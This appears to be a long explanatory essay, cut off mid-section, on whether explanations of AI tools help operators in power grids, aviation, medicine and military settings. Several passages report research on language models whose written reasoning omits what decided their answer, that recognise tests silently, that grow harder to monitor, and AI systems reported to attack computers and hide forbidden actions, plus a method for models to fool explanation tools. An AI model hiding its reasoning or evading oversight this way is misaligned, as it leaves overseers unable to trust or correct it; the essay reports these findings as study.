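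On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and to disclose their policies for it. The inquiry so far relies on the utilities' own descriptions, although Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, called it an audit. The commission will compare the utilities' procedures with accepted frameworks for governing AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Its concerns include hallucinations, "transparency issues" and "functional brittleness".

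The utilities will also have to report twice a year and state whether each model is generative or more traditional machine learning, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). A utility could complete this inventory without being able to explain any of its models' outputs, but a regulator needs to know where the models are before it can ask about explanations. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. In most of these uses, someone can look at the equipment before acting.

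### Why Texas wants explanations

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90 percent of the state's electric load, has made one of the more detailed cases for explainable AI in a control room. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) attributes the slow adoption of AI there partly to poor explainability. Power-system experts rely on their knowledge and experience, and if they can't see how a model reached a recommendation, they may hesitate to trust it, especially where reliability is crucial.

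ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, already uses machine learning to forecast how much energy the state's batteries hold and how much power will be used by large customers that can cut their consumption quickly, such as cryptocurrency mines. The forecasts are updated every hour and cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, as well as the next day and the next week. The tools average seven kinds of model and use an additional neural network for some extreme weather.

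In *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML*, ERCOT managers Tirupati and Fu (2025) list requirements for grid software that include reproducible, interpretable and traceable results. Their reasons include grid reliability, legal disputes and the money at stake in the power market. They propose explanations that show how much the weather, time of day, electricity price or grid stress affects a forecast of flexible load.

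An operator could use an explanation to judge whether a forecast is reliable. Suppose a model predicts that large customers will cut their demand by 500 MW at 5 p.m., and the main reason given is a high price. If the operator knows that the price data stopped updating at 3 p.m., she has a specific reason to doubt the forecast and can arrange for more generation. Without the explanation, she would see only the 500 MW figure, which is believable.

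Tirupati and Fu also expect better forecasts and a more reliable grid, but they don't report testing whether operators do better with explanations. ERCOT also faces obstacles other than opacity. In its white paper, ERCOT says that fixing poor data should be the top priority, since much of what its systems collect is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access. It also says that few of its staff are ready to develop machine-learning tools.

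ERCOT's next tool may show a more modest use for explanation. The program, which is still in development, uses statistics and machine learning to find anomalies in real-time market prices and identify their causes. Most of these anomalies come from faulty input data, and ERCOT's rule-based checks could miss some for more than six months. Someone can easily confirm a suspected input error by looking up the data.

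### Controllers who learn where a tool goes wrong

Air traffic controllers work well with tools they know are unreliable. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, describe watching controllers work in two British operations rooms and in training sessions, and holding discussions with 12 controllers and with instructors. The controllers' software predicts which aircraft may come too close to each other. One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts one tool flagged "were never conflicts", and that the skill lay in weeding these out. Another considered a tool correct about 90 percent of the time and knew from experience when to be careful.

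Controllers learn partly from one another when to trust a tool. They work in groups called watches, whose members share the same shifts, and they swap tips about what a tool is good for. Different watches use the same tool in somewhat different ways. Controllers trust a tool more in some situations than in others, and they keep adjusting this as they gain experience. Procter and Rouncefield call these patterns of trust "trust contours".

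This seriously challenges the idea that operators must know the reasons for an output. A controller who can predict when the software will raise a false alarm has much of the benefit of an explanation, even without knowing the cause. But she can learn the pattern only because false alarms are frequent and she soon finds out which ones were false. A missile-warning officer may never see a real attack, and may see few false alarms that look like one. Retraining a model could also change where it fails without anyone telling the operators who had learned its old weaknesses.

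The researchers studied existing tools, not the AI agents that the project hopes to introduce, and they did not measure how often controllers dismissed real alerts. Procter and Rouncefield don't think that experience will be enough. They want the new agents to be transparent so that controllers can connect an agent's actions with the circumstances in which it takes them.

*Strategic Conformance*, a 2016 study by Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn, tested whether 16 professional air traffic controllers were more likely to accept advice that matched their own way of solving a problem. In a simulator, the advice was sometimes actually a replay of the controller's own earlier solution to the same traffic conflict, and sometimes a colleague's different but workable solution. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and faster. Operators may therefore accept advice because its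 explanation matches how they already think, even when the advice is wrong.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

People miss many of a machine's errors when they have no explanation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft while monitoring gauges, some with the help of a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

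Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In a related 1998 simulator study by Mosier and her colleagues, airline pilots got a false message that an engine was on fire. The pilots shut the engine down even though the other instruments showed it was healthy. Many later remembered seeing another sign of fire that had not been there.

One of the best tests of whether an explanation would help comes from medicine. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases that included chest X-rays. Some cases came with an AI model's diagnosis, and some of these also had a picture showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, for example to diagnose pneumonia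 in patients aged 80 or over. The pictures for these models highlighted features unrelated to the illness, such as bone.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73 percent without AI |
|---|---|
| Sound model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

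The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is discouraging because the screen showed evidence of the bias and the clinicians were qualified to recognise it. But they were taking an online survey, and grid operators or missile-warning crews could get far more practice with a single tool.

Showing people exactly how a model works can make them worse at noticing its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's full, simple formula, and others saw only its predicted price. Those who saw the formula were better at working out what the model would predict, at least when it used few inputs, but worse at noticing and correcting large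 errors, such as a badly wrong price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, also from 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had participants judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law-school entrance test, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the human-AI teams more accurate than advice without explanations did.

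Results are more encouraging for tasks in which an explanation makes the AI's answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 731 people mazes to solve with AI help. Solving a difficult maze takes a long time, but following a highlighted path to see whether it hits a wall takes seconds. Explanations of this kind reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. They made little difference when the maze was easy enough to solve without help, or when checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the maze.

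This helps explain the other results. The highlighted X-ray did not prove or disprove pneumonia, so a clinician still had to make the whole diagnosis. A grid operator, like the maze solver, can sometimes check the AI's answer directly. If an AI tool recommends opening a switch to relieve a line, the operator can run the ordinary power-flow program to see whether that would work. The result doesn't show why the model chose that switch, but it may be all the explanation the operator needs.

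Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, from 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than those who simply got a suggestion with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that best protected them from following wrong suggestions. A utility that chose its tools by operators' preferences might end up with the less safe ones.

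### The evidence from nuclear control rooms

Engineers who design control rooms for nuclear power plants have studied a related idea, automation transparency, for years. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory, write that operators of a highly automated plant must be able to understand and predict the automation, and that after a failure the plant's owners and regulators must be able to find out how and why it happened. The researchers note that designers also use "transparency" for the opposite idea, a system that works so smoothly that its user doesn't notice it. By their account, Boeing intended the 737 MAX's MCAS program to be transparent in that sense.

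Their main target is the most influential model for designing transparent displays, which came from US military research. In this model, a display should show three levels of information, starting with what an automated agent is trying to do, then its reasoning, and then what it expects to happen and how sure it is. The model predicts that operators will perform better as a display adds these levels.

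Skraaning and colleagues judged that the evidence did not yet validate the predicted benefits of transparency. Performance improved as predicted only sometimes, and effects on workload were mostly weak. Some experiments found a convincing effect on trust, but others found one only in part of the data. One experiment found small improvements in how well operators understood the situation, and another found none. All the experiments concerned military decision aids. Displays that supposedly had the same level of transparency showed different information, so it is hard to tell what produced any benefits.

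Skraaning and Jamieson were open to transparency, and had published a paper in 2019 on its benefits for human performance. A later review by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues covered 17 experiments with various kinds of automation. It found that transparency often helped operators perform better and understand the situation, without a clear increase in workload. This suggests that well-designed transparency can help, but a utility can't assume that its own display will. It would have to test the display on its own operators and include some wrong advice in the test.

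### Two military shootdowns

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian boats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. Sailors told the captain, Will Rogers, that the plane was descending towards them, but the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

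The crew acted against what the computer had recorded, which is closer to the opposite of automation bias, though writers often cite the case as an example of it. The navy's investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the data without realising it. Rogers, who was also fighting a surface battle, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

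The large display in front of Rogers did not show the aircraft's altitude. A sailor had to read it from a smaller screen and compare it with an earlier reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The navy's review recommended looking into a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large display. Seeing "ascending" there might have saved the airliner, whereas an account of how Aegis tracks aircraft would not have helped Rogers in those minutes.

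Two shootdowns by the Patriot air-defence system are better examples of automation bias. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both of its crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. On April 2, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

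The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world, not just Iraq's. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. Their battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so they had limited information about what else was in the air. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

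Because engineers had written the Patriot's classification rules, the system could have accurately reported that the object's flight path matched the rule for an anti-radiation missile and that the object had not identified itself as friendly. This explanation might have made the crew more confident, since both facts were correct and together suggested an attack. It would have left out how rarely an object that matched the rule would be hostile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The crew needed evidence from outside the system, such as the routes of returning aircraft.

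### An explanation for the next few minutes

These cases suggest a limit on length. Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so an operator who can spare 20 seconds can read about 80 words, and fewer under stress. A ranking of 400 inputs does not fit. An AI tool in a grid control room might instead display something like this:

> Lower plant C by 80 MW before 5:40 p.m. Otherwise, if line A fails after that time, line B will carry 112 percent of its limit. This assumes the steel mill stays on, but the latest reading from its meter is nine minutes old. The separate power-flow program gives 109 percent. The model's training data includes few days this hot. You can reverse the reduction within four minutes.

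The message is under 80 words, and the operator can use every part of it. She knows from the deadline how long she can spend checking, and from the last sentence what would happen if she made a mistake. That consequence is described in terms she already uses, because her job includes keeping line B within its limit if line A fails. She can phone the steel mill to check, just as the operator in Texas could doubt a forecast that relied on old prices. The second program gives her another easy check, like following the path through the maze.

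The sentence about hot days covers when the model may be unreliable, which explanations often omit. One of the four principles that Tirupati and Fu take from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is that an AI system should identify when it lacks the confidence or data to give a reliable result. An operator can learn from experience when a system is unreliable in common situations, as the air traffic controllers did, but she has no experience of the rare ones. The message is also of little use if the steel mill did not actually determine the model's output, and showing that it did is a separate problem.

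Operators don't need to know the root cause of an alarm in the minutes after it sounds. During both of NORAD's false alarms, officers checked the radars and satellites directly, found that none had detected missiles, and concluded within minutes that there was no attack, without knowing what had caused the alarm. They could do this because they still had access to the separate sensors. An AI system that merges hundreds of feeds into one picture would need to show which sensors had detected an object and which should have but had not, and let the crew check those sensors directly.

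## Whether explanations of machine-learning models are true

Suppose the AI tool that mentioned the steel mill had really relied on the day of the week. The operator would phone the mill, learn that it was running normally, and trust the forecast for no good reason.

Nobody has a list of a model's true reasons against which to check an explanation, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They can change the factor that an explanation names and see whether the output changes too. They can also scramble the model's parameters and see whether the explanation changes, as it should if it describes that particular model.

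### Scores for each input

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its share of a model's output. The best-known method uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing winnings fairly among players who had cooperated. The score of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the others vary over typical values. The second bracket is the change in that average when input *i* joins the group. The first bracket is a weight that makes φᵢ the average of this change over every order in which the inputs could join.

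Suppose a model forecasts demand from only the temperature and the hour. Its average forecast is 1,000 MW, but it forecasts 1,500 MW for 5 p.m. on a day of 35°C. If the model has only the temperature, it forecasts 1,200 MW on average, and if it has only the hour, 1,100 MW. With two inputs, each weight is one half:

- temperature: ½ × (1,200 − 1,000) + ½ × (1,500 − 1,100) = 300 MW
- hour: ½ × (1,100 − 1,000) + ½ × (1,500 − 1,200) = 200 MW

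The scores add up to 500 MW, the gap between this forecast and the average one. But suppose another model forecasts 1,300 MW from the temperature alone, 1,200 MW from the hour alone, and the same 1,500 MW from both. Its scores are also 300 and 200. In this model, heat adds 300 MW whatever the hour, while in the original, much of the extra demand appears only when heat and late afternoon coincide. If the 1,500 MW forecast turned out to be wrong, an engineer with only the scores couldn't tell whether to expect a similar error on a hot night.

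Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). For models as flexible as neural networks, using scores of this kind to predict how the model would respond to a changed input can be no better than random guessing.

Calculating exact scores requires 32 groups for five inputs and more than 10¹²⁰ for the load-shedding network's 400 inputs, so software such as SHAP estimates the scores. Another method, LIME, makes many small changes to one case and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs.

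Both methods may feed the model combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur, such as 35°C at 4 a.m. in January. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated by race on real cases but gave unbiased results on the artificial ones. The explanations often failed to show the discrimination. A dishonest vendor could use the same technique to deceive a utility that relied on such explanations to check the vendor's model.

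In the best-known test of attribution, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues examined methods that highlight the pixels behind an image-recognition network's answers. They replaced the networks' parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, until the networks could no longer recognise anything. Two of the methods kept producing almost the same pictures, because they were mostly tracing the outlines of objects. Other methods passed, including the simplest one. The researchers did not test SHAP. Later critics found faults in the randomisation test, so passing or failing it does not settle whether a method is faithful.

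*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several newer techniques for studying a network's insides can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which brain-scan data, deliberately analyzed without a statistical correction, seemed to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) similarly calls for measures of whether explanations are faithful and stable.

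### Grass in the cooling water

The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey draws cooling water from a river. Grass and debris collect in the plant's waterboxes, the chambers through which water enters the condenser, and reduce the flow. After workers cleaned one waterbox in August 2018, the plant's output rose by 30 to 40 MW. *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption* (Agarwal, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes how Idaho National Laboratory and the plant's owner trained models to detect this fouling.

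The models used five measurements: how much the water warms up passing through, the pump motor's current, and three temperatures inside the motor. One model, made of many decision trees, was right on 89.3 percent of the readings from a pump left out of training.

SHAP and LIME both ranked the warming of the water first. This makes physical sense, because a smaller flow heats up more when it carries away the same heat. The ranking also fits a check in which the researchers hid one measurement at a time for a single reading from February 2018. Hiding the warming lowered the model's estimated probability of fouling from 94 to 68 percent, while hiding the motor current lowered it only to 82 percent.

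For two other models, a random forest and a neural network, SHAP ranked the temperature of the motor's outer bearing second, while LIME ranked the motor current second. The plant's engineers consider motor current one of the main signs of fouling.

In one example, a low bearing temperature counted as evidence of fouling, although a clogged waterbox has no obvious way to cool a bearing. Agarwal and colleagues noticed that the bearing's temperature follows the seasons and that fouling is more frequent in winter, so the model had probably learned a seasonal pattern. This helped on average, since adding the bearing temperature to the water's warming and the motor current raised the random forest's accuracy on test data from 80.1 to 85.5 percent. But relying on it might make the model slower to recognise fouling in summer, when the 2018 case occurred.

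Here an explanation came close to predicting the next failure. It suggested that the model would miss more fouling in warm months, which an engineer could check by counting the missed cases in each month. The method worked because the model had only five inputs and the researchers knew what each meant physically.

Even so, the scores describe the model, not the pump. When the researchers retrained the random forest without the top-ranked measurement, its test accuracy hardly changed (83.8 percent with it, 83.4 without), probably because the other measurements contain much of the same information. An investigator who blamed a wrong output on the top-ranked input and retrained the model without it might find that the new model made the same mistake. For the network with 400 inputs, attribution would identify inputs to investigate but would not predict whether removing them would correct the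 mistake.

### What a language model writes about its own reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text appeals to a grid operator as an explanation because anyone can read it, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer, because training often rewards right answers without checking that the written reasoning is accurate.

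Researchers test whether a model explains its answers faithfully by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the most influential version of this test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their test Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint that decided its answer in 25 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. Young tested 12 models with publicly available parameters on 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge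 hints more often.

These results don't show that models became more honest within a year. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, almost double its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more blatant, his scoring was more generous, and DeepSeek may have updated the model. When he scored the same 10,276 answers by a different method, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but even by Young's higher figure, DeepSeek-R1 left out the decisive factor about a quarter of the time.

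The type of hint also made a large difference:

| What the hint told the model | Cases in which its reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data in the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

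The lowest rate is the most worrying for a control room. An AI tool that reads the shift log will often see its own earlier recommendations. If it repeats one mainly because it gave the same advice before, its written reasons may well leave that out, and the operator will think the tool has reassessed the problem.

A utility that stored only a model's final answers would lose most of the evidence that the model had acknowledged the hint. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for words related to the hint in the models' reasoning and in the final answers that users see. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 percent of cases, and in neither text in 11.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of its 819 final answers, although 93 percent of its reasoning texts did. Some of the search words are as common as "source" and "evaluation", so a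 match doesn't prove that the model acknowledged the hint.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions to hard mathematics problems for illogical shortcuts that a model presented as sound reasoning. People confirmed such shortcuts in 13 of 69 solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 5 of 114 when the model used its extended thinking mode. In a separate conversation, the standard model found an illogical step in all 13, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions, which weakens the evidence that it could recognise its own errors.

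Defenders of written reasoning reply that it can be useful even when it is incomplete. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that a monitor reading a model's reasoning can still catch a lot of bad behaviour. This is true as long as the models reason in writing. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

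After a failure, an investigator can use the model's written reasoning as a lead, but has to test it on the model before predicting the next failure. If the reasoning leaves out the decisive factor, the investigator can't tell from the text alone.

### Looking inside the network

An investigator who could see what a model computes would not have to rely on what it writes. Mechanistic interpretability tries to make this possible by identifying the parts inside a network and how they work together.

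A single neuron (one of the network's basic units) often seems to respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network hard to explain. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore train a replacement model that imitates parts of the original using more interpretable units called features. A feature might be active whenever the text is about Texas, for example. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of which features activated which others on the way to the output.

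*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used 30 million such features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which then helped to produce "Austin", suggesting that the model had not just memorised the answer. The graph describes only the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the explanation passed a direct test that few other methods pass.

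The same tools can show that a model's explanation of its own reasoning is false. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude added 36 and 59, one path inside the model roughly estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the standard school method of carrying the one.

Anthropic's researchers also explained one kind of failure well enough to predict other cases of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit that makes it decline questions by default. A "known entity" feature switches this circuit off when the model recognises a name. If the model has no other information about the person, it then invents an answer. Engineers can therefore expect questions about names that are only slightly familiar to be risky. The researchers also caused the failure deliberately by activating the relevant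 features, which made the model state repeatedly that Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise, plays chess.

This is as good as the account of the factory motors, but such successes are hard to get. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they saw only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In March 2025, a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

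*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, faster method. It trains one language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a further model to reconstruct that activity from the description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description could in principle improve the reconstruction while misleading a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

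Some researchers now think that networks were never as tangled as they seemed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in a large Chinese language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job. Even knowing what each neuron does would not explain how millions of them combine to produce a particular mistake.

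Shone and Dunlap (2026) nevertheless found, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that neurons help auditors discover hidden behaviours in retrained models. They also tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If other retraining does the same, the second utility's network could pass every test for its mistake and still contain the fault.

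Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that the team was concentrating on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes that change.

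The team still wants to explain failures. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need for root-cause analysis, since AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team has dropped only the requirement to understand everything first, much as an accident investigator studies the part that broke rather than the whole aircraft. But without a complete account, nobody can rule out other causes of the same failure. Lindsey also considers tools that translate internal activity into text too unreliable to be the main line of defence.

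Nearly all these results come from language models, where researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it. A load-shedding network takes in voltages and switch positions rather than text, so its engineers would have to work out what each feature means from the grid states that activate it. But the network is far smaller than Claude, and they could compare its features with the known physics of the grid.

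### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that engineers should usually choose models people can understand directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score, when the stakes are high. She argues that a separate explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere, because people could then use the explanation and discard the model. If the explanation matches the model in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a user doesn't know which kind of case she is looking at.

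Rudin argues that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful measurements in a table, although many engineers object to them as less accurate. Such data are often noisy enough for many different models to fit about equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. People who can read a model also notice and correct errors in the data, which makes the next version more accurate.

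One of her examples is a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that may use more than 130 inputs. Both were right only about two times in three, so the example shows only that a simple model can match one that is not very accurate.

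Rudin's view also comes from work on New York City's power grid, where she helped Consolidated Edison predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. By her account, simple statistics and a better understanding of the company's records improved the predictions more than the latest machine-learning methods did.

More recent evidence mostly supports her view for data in tables. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of readable model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. The readable models added up one curve per input, so a person could see how the forecast changed with an input such as temperature. But opaque models have been improving too. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a neural network that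 outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows, so a utility that tested its options a few years ago would have to test them again.

The waterbox data contain five meaningful measurements, so they seem well suited to Rudin's approach. Agarwal and colleagues compared three complex models with each other but not with a short list of rules, so their results don't show how much accuracy they would have lost by using a readable model.

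Vinuesa and colleagues describe another way to get a readable model, in which a computer searches for a short equation that fits the data. One such method starts with a library of possible terms and keeps as few as it can. The approach suits systems that obey physical laws, and engineers can require the equation to respect a law such as conservation of energy. It might work for modeling a grid's frequency just after a power plant fails, because a few quantities largely determine that frequency.

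Rudin's approach works much less well when individual inputs mean nothing by themselves, as with pixels in a picture of a runway. Her own group has built image-recognition networks that explain an answer by displaying similar parts of training pictures. But in 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that such a network can rate two image patches as similar when people see no resemblance. A list of rules also becomes unreadable if it is long enough to use all 400 grid measurements.

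A readable model can still be wrong. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a readable model of pneumonia deaths in which asthma appeared to lower a patient's risk. Hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which improved their survival. Doctors could see the mistake in the model and remove it, but in an opaque model it might have gone unnoticed. People still have to check a readable model for mistakes, and the apartment-price experiments showed that they can miss a bad prediction even when they can see the formula.

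Of the four approaches, only a readable model can reliably meet the full definition of an explanation. Suppose the second utility had used a rule that cuts off 50 MW if the voltage at one substation is low and a certain switch is open. After the wrong blackout, the utility's investigator could have listed every other grid state in which the rule would cut off power. He would still have had to find out why the voltage reading was low, as his counterpart did with the factory motors.

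The utility could train a readable model on the same simulated emergencies and count how many more customers it cut off than the neural network did. If the difference was a few hundred homes a year, the neural network would be hard to justify. If it was a few hundred thousand, Rudin's argument would not settle the matter, because it relies on the difference being small.

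## How far testing can stand in for explanation

If a neural network would leave far fewer people without power than any readable model, a utility may want to use it and rely on thorough testing instead of an explanation. Medicine has long relied on testing in a similar way. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London drew on that history to make what is probably the strongest case against requiring explanations.

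Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Some convincing explanations, on the other hand, have harmed patients. Surgeons once removed as much breast tissue as they could from women with cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, careful evidence that something works matters more than a theory of why it works. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his warning that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless it brings patients other benefits.

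London would require more than good results on test data before trusting a model. He wants regulators to limit each model to the specific task on which it has proved accurate in trials against current practice, and to keep checking it in use.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate diagnosis doesn't guarantee a healthier patient, because the result also depends on what doctors and patients do with it. A less accurate model that doctors understand might therefore save more lives. This is possible, but the X-ray experiment gives it little support, since explanations barely protected clinicians from a biased model. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act by themselves, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

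London's argument also applies less well to power grids than to medicine. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where he accepts that explanations can justify decisions because experts know the causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand. A power grid is closer to a bridge than to a patient with depression, because engineers know the physics of its circuits.

### What a trial can count

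Suppose 400 of 5,000 patients taking a new heart drug die, compared with 500 of 5,000 taking the old one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 trials. The trial works because deaths are common enough to count and because one patient's reaction doesn't affect another's. If the drug turns out to be harmful, doctors can stop prescribing it.

Testing can stand in for explanation with some of the AI used on power grids. A model that forecasts demand every five minutes makes 288 forecasts a day, and the utility soon learns how wrong each one was. The errors aren't independent, since a heatwave can throw off every forecast in an afternoon, but a year of data covers many afternoons. If the model is more accurate than its predecessor over that year, the utility has good reason to use it without an explanation of how it works.

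Drug trials are poor at ruling out rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the true risk could still be as high as one in 1,000. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug, and some harms become apparent only after many people have taken it. Nuclear command can't rely on this approach, because even one mistaken launch could be catastrophic.

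### Three divided by the failure rate

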